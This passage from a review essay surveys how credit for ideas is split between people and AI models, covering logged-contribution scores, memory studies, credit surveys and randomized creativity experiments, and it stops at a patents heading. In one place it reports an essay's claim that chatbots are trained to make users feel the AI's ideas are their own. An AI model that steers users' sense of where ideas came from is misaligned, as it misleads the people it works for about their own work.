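The scores can also give a model too much credit, because they depend on how strongly an action is connected to a requirement but not on how much the requirement matters to the result. Suppose the chatbot in the lighthouse example also says that the story must be in the present tense, contain no dialogue and end at dawn. If nothing the user said influenced these choices, the chatbot earns another 15 points for shaping. It then has 18 points to the user's 6, and its share rises from a third to three quarters. Yet the ship's point of view probably matters more to the story than these three requirements combined.

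The problem can arise whenever a method adds up recorded actions. A participant who edited photographs in Sahni and colleagues' study felt that the tool's record gave too little weight to an early instruction to add snow. The participant had accepted the result with little further discussion, so there was little activity to count. Sahni and colleagues used equal weights by default because they had no evidence for any others. CoTrace's scale from 1 to 5 is more detailed, but no experiment has established that a direct statement is worth five weak hints.

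*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a report on research conversations. The report counts the turns that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result, and it counts corrections by the human and by the AI separately. It also identifies where the research changed direction, quotes the decisive words and describes what each side contributed. It gives no overall score or percentage for the AI, because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and the human's final approval have no common unit.

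This approach suits key ideas better because a single sentence can appear as a turning point no matter how many minor details surround it. But someone must still judge which turns would have changed the next answer. Eigner and colleagues therefore recommend stating the counting rule and giving two totals when a case is borderline. They have not run the report on their own worked example, so it is hard to tell how well different readers would agree.

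### Coding whole ideas by hand

Another way to stop small details from outweighing an idea is to judge the idea as a whole. *CommSketch* (Shi, Quek and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of 24 people with some design training or experience. Each spent 30 minutes sketching ideas for toasters on a tablet, with an AI that could interpret the sketches, make suggestions and generate images. Half could also explain their sketches aloud as they drew, and the AI received a transcript.

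Afterwards, the participants reviewed their sessions and confirmed where one idea ended and the next began. Researchers then read the whole history of each idea, including sketches, messages and images, and assigned it one of four patterns:

| Pattern | How the idea developed |
|---|---|
| Human-only | The person used none of the AI's contributions |
| Human-led | The person set the direction and used some AI input to realise or refine the idea |
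| Co-evolution | The person and the AI built on each other's contributions |
| AI-led | The AI mainly set the direction, and the person selected or accepted its proposals |

Two researchers coded the ideas independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). CoTrace's manual validation has no such check because only one person did it.

One participant sketched a toaster shaped like a yellow bus, which the AI mistook for a real vehicle. The participant corrected the AI and specified that the headlights should light up when the toast was ready. The AI then produced the image, but the researchers coded the idea as human-led. Another participant drew a freezer with a toaster on top and asked how to integrate the two. The AI suggested an insulated compartment and ways to manage the heat, and the participant asked for a prototype that included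 them. The researchers coded this as co-evolution.

Co-evolution was the most frequent pattern for four of the 12 participants who could speak while sketching and for one of the 12 who could not. For everyone else, the most frequent pattern was human-led or a tie between human-led and co-evolution. The two groups gave similar ratings of how much they owned the designs.

Under this scheme, twenty minor requests cannot outweigh the idea they belong to. But a single label doesn't show who supplied the key idea. The participant thought of combining a freezer and a toaster, and the AI suggested ways to make it work. "Co-evolution" describes the exchange well, but someone who read only the label might think they came up with the combination together.

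The patterns also depend on how the coder interprets the direction of an idea. *A Taxonomy of Human-MLLM Interaction in Early-Stage Sketch-Based Design Ideation* (Shi and Choo, 2026), an earlier study of 12 designers, used the same four categories for the same toaster task. On average, 34.8 per cent of a participant's ideas were co-evolution, 30.6 per cent AI-led, 28.5 per cent human-led and 6.2 per cent human-only. A single researcher did the coding, and Shi and Choo caution that the four categories simplify what is probably a continuous range.

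One of their examples of an AI-led idea was a toaster that fires the toast like a rocket from a launch station. The participant thought of the launch station and described it in words, and the AI decided what the toaster looked like. *CommSketch* does not count an idea as AI-led just because the AI produced the final image, so a coder using its definitions might well have called the same toaster human-led.

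## Asking people whose idea it was

The simplest way to find out who supplied an idea is to ask the people involved. Disclosure statements, interviews and anecdotes from AI laboratories all rely on such self-reports. Their accuracy depends on whether people remember where their ideas came from and are willing to say so, and experiments have found problems with both.

### Remembering an idea but not its source

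Psychologists distinguish item memory, knowing that one has come across something before, from source memory, knowing where, when or how. Someone may remember a joke perfectly but not who told it, and later think they made it up. Mistaking a memory for a new idea in this way is called cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. George Harrison's unintended copying of a song by the Chiffons is a well-known case.

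According to the leading theory of source memory, the source monitoring framework, people work out where a memory came from by its features, such as sounds, the setting or traces of mental effort. An idea that people remember working on can therefore feel like their own.

In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had students in groups of four take turns thinking of unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Each student then wrote down three improvements to each of half the group's ideas, imagined another quarter and did nothing with the rest. A week later, the students tried to list only their own ideas. On average, they wrongly claimed 0.26 of the 12 ideas from other people that they had left alone, 0.50 of the 12 they had imagined and about 1.4 of every 12 they had improved. It made no difference whether they had improved an idea for their own use or for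 an older person's. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea is so similar to inventing one that people later confuse the two.

People also credit their own ideas to others. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016), people generated ideas in pairs and later recalled either their own or their partner's. They listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than they listed their partner's as their own. But Hollins and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the pattern was reversed for ideas that people had worked to improve.

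Writing up a chatbot's suggestion is a lot like improving another student's idea. Ruth could easily come to believe that the chatbot's thesis was hers.

### The AI Memory Gap experiment

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory in 184 adults in the UK and the US. Each participant first suggested five ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each idea was one to three keywords long, for example "promote eco-friendly materials". Participants then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas.

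Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, which produced four combinations. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. When participants used it, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting words. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot.

About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. The screen showed the problem and the sentence but not the original keywords. If participants remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the underlying idea alone or with AI support, then answered the same question about the sentence. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

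| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about idea | Correct about sentence | Confidence about idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

Participants did worst when the chatbot supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence themselves. They correctly identified whose idea it was only 37.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. There were only two possible answers, so they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own in the other 62 per cent of cases. When they supplied the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they credited the chatbot with 36 per cent of their ideas.

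In these two mixed workflows, participants credited the AI with about 38 per cent of the ideas it had supplied and 36 per cent of those it had not, so their answers gave almost no information about who had supplied an idea.

Ruth's and Daniel's cases match the two mixed workflows. Ruth would probably remember the chatbot's thesis as her own and give the model too little credit. Daniel might make the opposite mistake and remember his own thesis as the chatbot's.

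Participants' confidence barely reflected these errors. In the worst condition, accuracy was 55 points lower than when participants had done everything themselves, but confidence was only about 5 points lower. In the mixed workflows, participants were about as confident in their wrong answers about ideas as in their right ones, so discarding the uncertain answers would not have helped much.

### Forgetting, guessing and clues in the text

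To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assumes a participant either recognises an item or doesn't and, if they do, either remembers its source or guesses. They estimated that participants remembered the source of 39 per cent of the ideas they recognised and 62 per cent of the sentences. When participants had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences, choosing AI 43 per cent of the time for ideas and 60 per cent of the time for sentences.

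The tendency to claim ideas is fairly mild. For an average chatbot idea that a participant recognised, these estimates give the following chance of a correct answer:

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 ≈ 0.65

For the participant's own ideas, the chance is 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57, or about 0.74.

These averages cannot explain the 37.7 per cent, because even participants who had forgotten every source and guessed at these rates would have chosen AI 43 per cent of the time. Something in the worst condition must have misled participants, probably the sentence on the screen. They had written it themselves, and a sentence in one's own style suggests that the idea behind it is one's own too. When asked about their strategies, 58 per cent of participants mentioned clues such as tone, grammar or British spelling.

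The same clue may explain why participants did better when the chatbot supplied both the idea and the sentence than in the mixed workflows. A participant who assumed, without remembering, that the idea and the sentence came from the same source would always be right in a consistent workflow and always wrong in a mixed one. Zindulka and colleagues instead conclude that consistent workflows support memory.

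Zindulka and colleagues reply that participants must have relied partly on memory, because they identified the source of sentences far more accurately than the 50–55 per cent people typically achieve when trying to spot AI-generated text. This argument is convincing for the sentences but less so for the ideas, which participants did not see. The distinction may not matter much, because people asked about a finished work usually have the text in front of them as well.

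The experiment may exaggerate the problem for key ideas. Participants produced 40 minor ideas in a single session, and fewer than one in ten guessed beforehand that the second session would be about memory. A mathematician may remember much better who suggested the decisive step in a proof. The record of sources was also imperfect. If a participant thought of eco-friendly materials and asked the chatbot to phrase the idea, the researchers counted it as made with AI and would have marked the participant wrong for later claiming it.

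### Knowing the source but not naming it

People may also remember that an AI wrote something and still not say so. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) showed this in two experiments from 2022, before the journal *Nature* had a policy on crediting AI.

In the first, 30 people produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of another written by the language model GPT-3, chose a third from three GPT-3 drafts and received a fourth that GPT-3 had written. They then posted the cards on a website and filled in an author field. When asked whom each text should belong to, participants tended to say the AI for all three kinds of GPT-3 postcard. But for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, and most put only their own name. They filled in the field during the same session, so forgetting is unlikely to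 explain this.

In the second experiment, 96 people received two postcards and were told that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha had written the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose the authors from a list that included the AI and Sasha. Seventy-one chose the AI and 79 chose Sasha.

For postcards that participants simply received, 23 per cent named the AI when the form had an empty field and 74 per cent did when it had a list. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the form probably made a large difference. Participants' sense of whether the text belonged to the AI was only weakly related to whether they named it, with a rank correlation of 0.24. A rise in the number of people who disclose AI use could therefore mean that they use it more, or only that the form has changed, for example by adding a checkbox.

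Willingness to disclose may also depend on the tool. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research in which programmers' willingness to disclose varied with how independently the AI system worked.

### How much credit people think an idea deserves

Some studies ask people how much credit a contribution deserves instead of who made it. In the survey by He and colleagues, employees of a large technology company generally gave an AI less credit than a colleague for the same help with a text. They rated each kind of help on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

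| Partner's contribution | AI | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Elaborates on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Turns notes and ideas into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Writes the full text on request | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The gap for new ideas was half as large as the gap for elaborating on existing ones and could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The evidence that people undercredit AI is therefore weaker for new ideas than for most other kinds of help.

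Participants also gave less credit for a new idea than for turning someone else's notes into a coherent text, whoever the partner was. By this standard, someone who suggested telling the lighthouse story from the ship's point of view would deserve less credit than someone who wrote up the notes. But participants were not told how important the new ideas were, so they may have had minor ones in mind.

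Partners received even less credit for ideas they only offered as recommendations on request. The rating was −1.64 for an AI and −1.54 for a colleague, which amounts to an acknowledgement but not authorship. One participant thought that whoever supplies the basic idea must be an author, while another said that using an AI's ideas in an article was not enough to make it a co-author.

Some of their reasons had nothing to do with the size of the contribution. One participant wanted authors to be people readers could contact, and another thought the purpose of attribution was to decide who gets paid.

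Formosa, Bankins and colleagues surveyed 602 people for *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2025) and also found that human assistants received more credit than AI for the same level of help. But the person being helped did not get more credit when the assistant was an AI. Participants' view of that person's authorship depended on how much help they had received. Ratings like these therefore cannot be read as shares of a fixed total, as Shapley values can.

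### What this means for statements and anecdotes

Suppose a research team has 100 ideas. The model supplies 20, which people write up, and people supply the other 80, which the model writes up. If the team members remember whose idea was whose as poorly as participants did in the mixed workflows, they will credit the model with about 8 of its 20 ideas and 29 of the people's 80. They will report that the model supplied about 37 per cent of the ideas, nearly twice the true share.

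In a second team, the model supplies 80 ideas and people supply 20, and each party again writes up the other's ideas. This team will credit the model with about 30 of its own ideas and 7 of the people's, which is again about 37 per cent of the total. The two teams' reports are the same, even though the first overcredits the model and the second undercredits it.

Real teams would probably do better, because some of their ideas matter more than a few keywords and some come from consistent workflows. But interviewing more people would not correct the error, because they would all tend to make the same mistakes. An interviewer would learn more by first asking who wrote up each idea, because that indicates which way the answer is likely to be wrong.

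*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) proposes that papers in information theory credit AI for individual components, such as a lemma or a counterexample. This is more informative than a general statement that the authors used AI, but it requires them to remember where each component came from.

The essay *Dead Cognitions* (2026) argues that the problem will grow because training rewards chatbots for making users feel that the AI's ideas are their own. If so, people would increasingly undercredit the model. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues cannot test it because it used one model and one delay.

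### Whether experts, notes and transcripts do better

A researcher might reply that professionals take more care over such things than paid volunteers do, and that they keep notes and transcripts.

Being careful does not seem to be enough to stop people from claiming others' ideas. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, offered participants money to avoid claiming other people's ideas, but participants still claimed more of the ideas they had improved. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, a digest of research, describes a later experiment in which the effect persisted even when participants had to explicitly consider the source of each idea. Both experiments concerned ideas from other people, not from AI.

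There is less evidence about expertise. Six of the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment said that sources were easier to remember for familiar topics, but the experiment did not compare experts with novices. Hollins and colleagues cite research from 1979 in which people judged how much supervisors and students had each contributed to a thesis. In this and similar tasks, the shares that partners claimed often added up to more than 100%. This may reflect biased memory, but it isn't proof, since counterfactual contributions can also add up to more than 100%.

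The case for transcripts is stronger because people can check them instead of relying on memory. Sahni and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that records change people's answers, but neither group checked whether the revised answers were more accurate.

Zindulka and colleagues withheld chat logs and notes to measure memory on its own, so their results do not show how much such records would help. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the experiment and letting half the participants consult their logs. The team also suggests testing people who know in advance that they will have to report their use of AI.

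Notes are probably less reliable than transcripts unless people write them during the work and record where each idea came from. A summary written a week later depends on the same memory that failed in the experiment. Even a complete transcript cannot show whether an idea the user typed came from somewhere else.

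## Comparing ideas made with and without a model

An experiment can show what people would have produced, on average, without a model, which a log or a memory cannot. Researchers randomly choose who may use a model and then compare the two groups' results.

If a teacher flips a coin to decide whether each student in a large class may use a chatbot for their essays, the two groups will be about equally talented and hard-working on average. The difference between their average marks therefore estimates the chatbot's average counterfactual contribution.

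This comparison does not show how to divide credit between the person and the model for any single essay. An average gain of 0.3 marks could mean that every essay gained 0.3, that three in ten gained one mark and the rest gained nothing, or that half gained 1.6 and half lost 1.

### Stories that began with an AI idea

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people in the UK write eight-sentence adventure stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers could not copy and paste it. Another 600 people rated the stories on a nine-point scale before learning about the AI ideas.

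Access to one idea raised the average novelty rating by 0.21 points (5.4 per cent), and access to five raised it by 0.31 points (8.1 per cent). Usefulness ratings, which covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book, rose by 3.7 per cent with one idea and 9.0 per cent with five.

These figures compare everyone who had access, including those who didn't use it, with everyone who did not have access. In the one-idea group, 82 of 100 writers asked for an idea. If the offer made no difference to the other 18, the average gain among those who asked was 0.21/0.82, or about 0.25 points.

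The gain also depended on the writer's creativity, measured beforehand by a short test in which participants named ten words as different from each other as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7 per cent, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. Writers with access to AI ideas rated their own stories about the same as unaided writers did, so surveying the writers would not have revealed the effect.

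### Measuring how similar ideas are

Doshi and Hauser also tested for homogenization, the growing similarity of works or ideas across people who use the same or similar models. Researchers usually measure this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures how similar their directions are:

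cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if the vectors are at right angles. The similarity of a set of texts is the mean cosine over all pairs.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three stories have the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). The cosines are 0.8 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C, so the mean is about 0.47. Now suppose C's writer uses an idea that also inspired the other two, and C moves to (0.6, 0.8). The cosines become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and the mean rises to about 0.79.

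Doshi and Hauser used a variant that compares each story with the average embedding of all the others in its group, and multiplied the result by 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are about 11 and 9 per cent of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores.

Writers with access to AI ideas also produced stories that were 4 points closer to their AI idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) also concludes, from a wider set of experiments, that exposure to AI suggestions is enough to make people's work more alike.

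The stories became more similar, but evaluators could still rate them as more novel because each evaluator read only six and could hardly notice that a plot recurred in dozens of others. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) treats novelty and quality as properties of a single idea, similarity as a property of a pair, and diversity as a property of a set. A model can therefore improve every story in a collection and still make the collection less varied.

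### Repeated ideas as evidence of where they came from

Homogenization can also help identify who contributed an idea. If many people who use a model independently arrive at the same idea, and people without it do not, the idea probably came from the model.

Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung ran experiments in which people did creative tasks with ChatGPT, with web searches or unaided. ChatGPT users' answers were rated more creative, and Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, obtained the same main results from the original data and code. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch then reanalysed the answers to see how much they overlapped. The clearest example of overlap came from a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine participants with ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze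 Castle", according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the research centre where Meincke and Terwiesch work.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT group's toy ideas were unique, compared with 100 per cent in the unaided group. Across five experiments, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, perhaps because the task left little room for variety. The data covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less varied than people's.

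Simple arithmetic shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose 20 of 100 people with a chatbot invent the castle, and 1 of 100 people without it does. Because chance formed the groups, only about 1 in 100 people in the chatbot group would have thought of the castle unaided. At least 19 of the 20 therefore owe it to the chatbot. If p₁ is the share of people who have the idea with the model and p₀ the share who have it without, then:

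minimum share owed to the model = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here it is (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.20, or 95 per cent. Any one of the 20 castles therefore almost certainly came from the chatbot, which makes this a rare case where we can infer a lot about a single work from group averages.

The method works only for ideas that recur. A model can also give an unusual idea to just one user, and in a comparison like this the idea would look like the user's own. The formula also doesn't credit the model with everything in the toy, since the experimenters supplied the brick and the fan. Participants may have contributed to the overlap too, because they often typed similar prompts. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that answers to the same prompt come from the same underlying distribution.

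### Whether another model or prompt gives different ideas

Meincke advised trying several models. This helps less if different models tend to produce the same ideas, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations, to more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, the mean similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

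If different models produce the same idea, that is evidence that a model supplied it, but not evidence of which one. It also reduces any particular model's counterfactual contribution, because the user could have got the idea from another model, just as people could have got calculus from Leibniz without Newton.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs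 exceeded 0.8.

Models still overlap, but less than the raw scores suggest. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times as many. A more cautious version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the low figure for unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, along with many rarer comparisons. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

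Neither team knows how often people would choose the river without a chatbot, though it has been a common metaphor since antiquity. This is the most important missing number for attribution. If 80 per cent of people with a chatbot write about a river and 20 per cent of unaided people do too, at least three quarters of the chatbot users' rivers are due to the model. If 70 per cent of unaided people do, that minimum falls to an eighth. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

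They also tested whether different prompts restore variety. Five alternatives asked for a creative metaphor, one without clichés, one inspired by an unexpected field, one by a poet known for startling images, or one different from what most models would write. All five spread the answers' embeddings more widely. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea made up about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified, down from 48 per cent.

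But the number of ideas did not clearly increase. The effective number of ideas (how many equally common ideas would give the same variety) rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that fit no single idea also roughly doubled, which makes the counts harder to interpret. Personas and reworded prompts therefore make a model's most common idea less dominant, but they have not been shown to make its ideas as varied as those of a group of people.

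### Letting the person or the model lead

Most of these comparisons treat access to a model as a single condition, although people can use a model in very different ways. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, recruited 502 people in the UK and analysed the results of 486. The task was to find a new use for a car's existing features, such as its cameras, lights or speakers. Chance assigned participants to one of five conditions, four of which used GPT-4.1:

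- In the model-led condition, participants wrote an idea of up to ten words, and the model rewrote and expanded it in one step.
- In the question condition, the model offered facts and analogies that pointed to alternative ideas, then asked questions about the one the participant chose.
- In the suggestion condition, the model proposed three alternatives and three ways to develop the result, and participants did the rewriting.
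- In the ordinary chatbot condition, participants could use the model however they liked.
- The control group worked without a model.

Four people from the innovation department of a car manufacturer rated each idea's originality and usefulness, and the average of these ratings was its quality score. Diversity was an idea's average distance from the others in its condition. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own on a seven-point scale.

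| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| No model | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |

Only the model-led and question conditions produced significantly better ideas than the control group. Model-led ideas had the highest quality but were the least diverse, while the question condition improved quality without reducing diversity. The ordinary chatbot did not reduce diversity either, whereas Meincke and his co-authors found that ChatGPT did. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because some participants' ideas did not strictly follow the task.

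The team also read 20 conversations from each of the four AI conditions. In the model-led condition, 90 per cent of participants accepted the rewritten idea without developing it further. They still rated their ownership of the idea at 5 out of 7 on average, perhaps because they had supplied the first ten words.

High ownership does not rule out a decisive contribution from the model. One participant in the question condition wanted to use car cameras for video calls. When the model mentioned that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, the participant changed the idea to using them to detect threats. A measure of ownership could easily miss this indirect influence.

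A second experiment asked 640 people for a product idea that students would buy for less than £40. The model-led and question conditions again improved quality, but the results for diversity changed. Suggestions, which had narrowed participants' ideas in the first experiment, now produced much more varied ideas than the model-led condition. The question condition produced less varied ideas than the ordinary chatbot. When the model developed the idea in several steps and participants chose among its proposals, the ideas were not clearly less varied than in the question condition. How much a model makes ideas more alike therefore depends on both the task and how people use the model.

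### Two models against two people

A person's feedback often looks like an important contribution in a log. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second copy of the model could provide that feedback instead. The three tasks were to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive employee parties and find ways for society to save water.

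In one condition, a copy of GPT-4 proposed a solution of 50 to 100 words, and another copy criticised it and scored its creativity out of 10. The first copy revised the solution until it got a 10, which took about four exchanges on average. In another condition, both copies proposed and criticised solutions. The team compared these AI pairs with a single copy that answered once and with 102 pairs of people working together in an online chat. Three trained evaluators rated all 1,212 solutions.

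Both kinds of AI pair produced more creative and more novel solutions than the human pairs on all three tasks. A single copy was also more creative than the human pairs on the first two tasks, and about as creative on the third. The AI pairs were more creative than the single copy on the first and third tasks, so the rounds of feedback seem to have helped.

Judging contributions from a chat log can undercredit the model. If a user tells a chatbot to make its proposal bolder, the user gets credit for shaping the result. But if a second copy of the model would have given equally good advice, the user's counterfactual contribution is small. Luan and colleagues did not test this directly, because no condition paired a person with a model.

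The comparison with people has weaknesses too. People sometimes hold back or make less effort in groups, and the experiment had no condition in which a person worked alone. It also lacked random assignment to human or AI pairs in the usual sense, since the AI pairs had no participants to assign. Because evaluators rated each solution individually, the experiment could not show whether a hundred AI pairs kept producing the same few ideas.

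### Research proposals and a biased AI judge

Research proposals are closer to professional work than toys or eight-sentence stories. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied 35 student teams, some working with AI and some without, that wrote one-page proposals on questions in machine learning and language processing. Each team submitted a first version and a revision a week later, which gave 70 proposals.

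Human reviewers rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Those written with AI scored 0.04 points higher on overall quality, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. Revision raised scores by 0.18 points, and teams with and without AI did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

The study found no significant advantage for AI, but it cannot rule out a moderate one, since the interval includes gains twice as large as that from revision. The comparison is also weaker than in a well-balanced randomized experiment. Both kinds of team addressed the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so a difference in scores could come from the questions. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the differences between conditions as associations, not as effects of AI alone.

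Language models then rated the same proposals. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human reviewers' scores. Its average error was 0.48 points, smaller than the 0.57 by which individual reviewers differed from the panel's average. But GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the proposals written with AI, averaging 3.90 points over all six ratings, compared with 3.76 for those written without it. The human reviewers gave both groups an average of 3.605.

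| Rating | Judge | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six ratings | GPT-4.1 | 3.90 | 3.76 |
| Average of six ratings | Human reviewers | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Overall quality | GPT-4.1 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Overall quality | Human reviewers | 3.45 | 3.41 |

GPT-4.1 and human judges disagreed most about how broadly an idea could apply. On this criterion, GPT-4.1 rated proposals written with AI 0.35 points higher than those written without it, while people rated them 0.16 points lower. Both judged the same proposals, so differences in research questions could explain the disagreement only if GPT-4.1 also tends to rate certain topics higher.

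The evidence of bias is suggestive but not conclusive. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's scores with human scores for each proposal, and the model's extra credit for AI-assisted work fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). It was significant in an analysis that treated the six criteria separately (p = 0.011). They reported this test only for GPT-4.1, so other models may not show the same bias.

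Such a bias can distort any experiment that uses a model to rate its results. Someone who relied on GPT-4.1's ratings here would credit AI with improving the proposals, although the human reviewers saw almost no difference.

### Detecting AI help from the outside

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a team's use of AI could be detected from its finished proposal. They gave two models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen3-14B, only the research question and the proposed method. They also trained a version of Qwen on 2,000 artificial examples derived from 1,000 research papers. For half of the examples, GPT-4.1 described a method using information from the original paper, and for the other half it devised one from the research question alone.

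The best results were 66 to 67 per cent correct, or 46 to 47 of the 70 proposals. Labelling every proposal as AI-assisted would have got 36 right. Without the extra training, Qwen got 47 per cent right on one version of the texts and 64 per cent on the other, which shows how much such results depend on how the text is presented.

The proposals therefore contain some evidence of AI help, but not enough to judge any individual team. The best of these detectors would be wrong about roughly one proposal in three. The 70 proposals also provide less evidence than 70 unrelated ones would, because each team wrote two versions of the same idea.

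IdeaLens did better on stories written from AI outlines, but one party had supplied the whole outline for each story. In the research teams, people and AI could both have contributed to every part of the method. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only whether a team had used AI. It would give the same label to a team that asked AI to check its notation and a team that took its central hypothesis from AI.

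### Limits of the experiments

Most of these tasks were short. An eight-sentence story leaves little room to develop or abandon a starting idea, and Doshi and Hauser think an AI idea could have a weaker effect in longer work. In most experiments, the person is also in charge and the AI assists. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that when AI does most of the work, the question becomes what the person adds. To answer it, researchers would have to remove the person from some stages and keep the model.

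The models are also old. Meincke and his co-authors analysed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Luan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people they recruited in December 2023. Current models are far more capable, so they could improve the quality of ideas much more. It is less certain that their ideas are more varied, because the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested still compared time to a river in four out of five answers.

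The choice of raters also matters. Doshi and Hauser used ordinary readers, who can say whether a story feels fresh but may not know that similar ones already exist. If a model repeats an unfamiliar plot from an old book, such readers could rate it highly novel. The specialists in Maier and colleagues' first experiment knew more about cars, but their ratings agreed only moderately.

Unaided control groups are also becoming hard to find. Doshi and Hauser excluded three people who admitted using AI when they were not supposed to, but others may have used it without admitting it. Suppose a model adds 0.30 points, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses one and gains just as much. The measured difference is then 0.24, which understates the model's effect.

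Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not establish who contributed the key ideas in most individual works. Readers in Doshi and Hauser's study rated stories as 8 per cent more novel when writers could request five AI ideas, but one of those writers may have taken a whole plot from GPT-4, while another requested nothing.

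## Patents: who conceived the invention

Experiments estimate what a model adds on average, but a patent examiner has to decide who had the idea behind a particular invention. A US patent must name all the inventors, meaning everyone who contributed to the invention's conception, and naming the wrong people can make the patent invalid.

### What counts as conception

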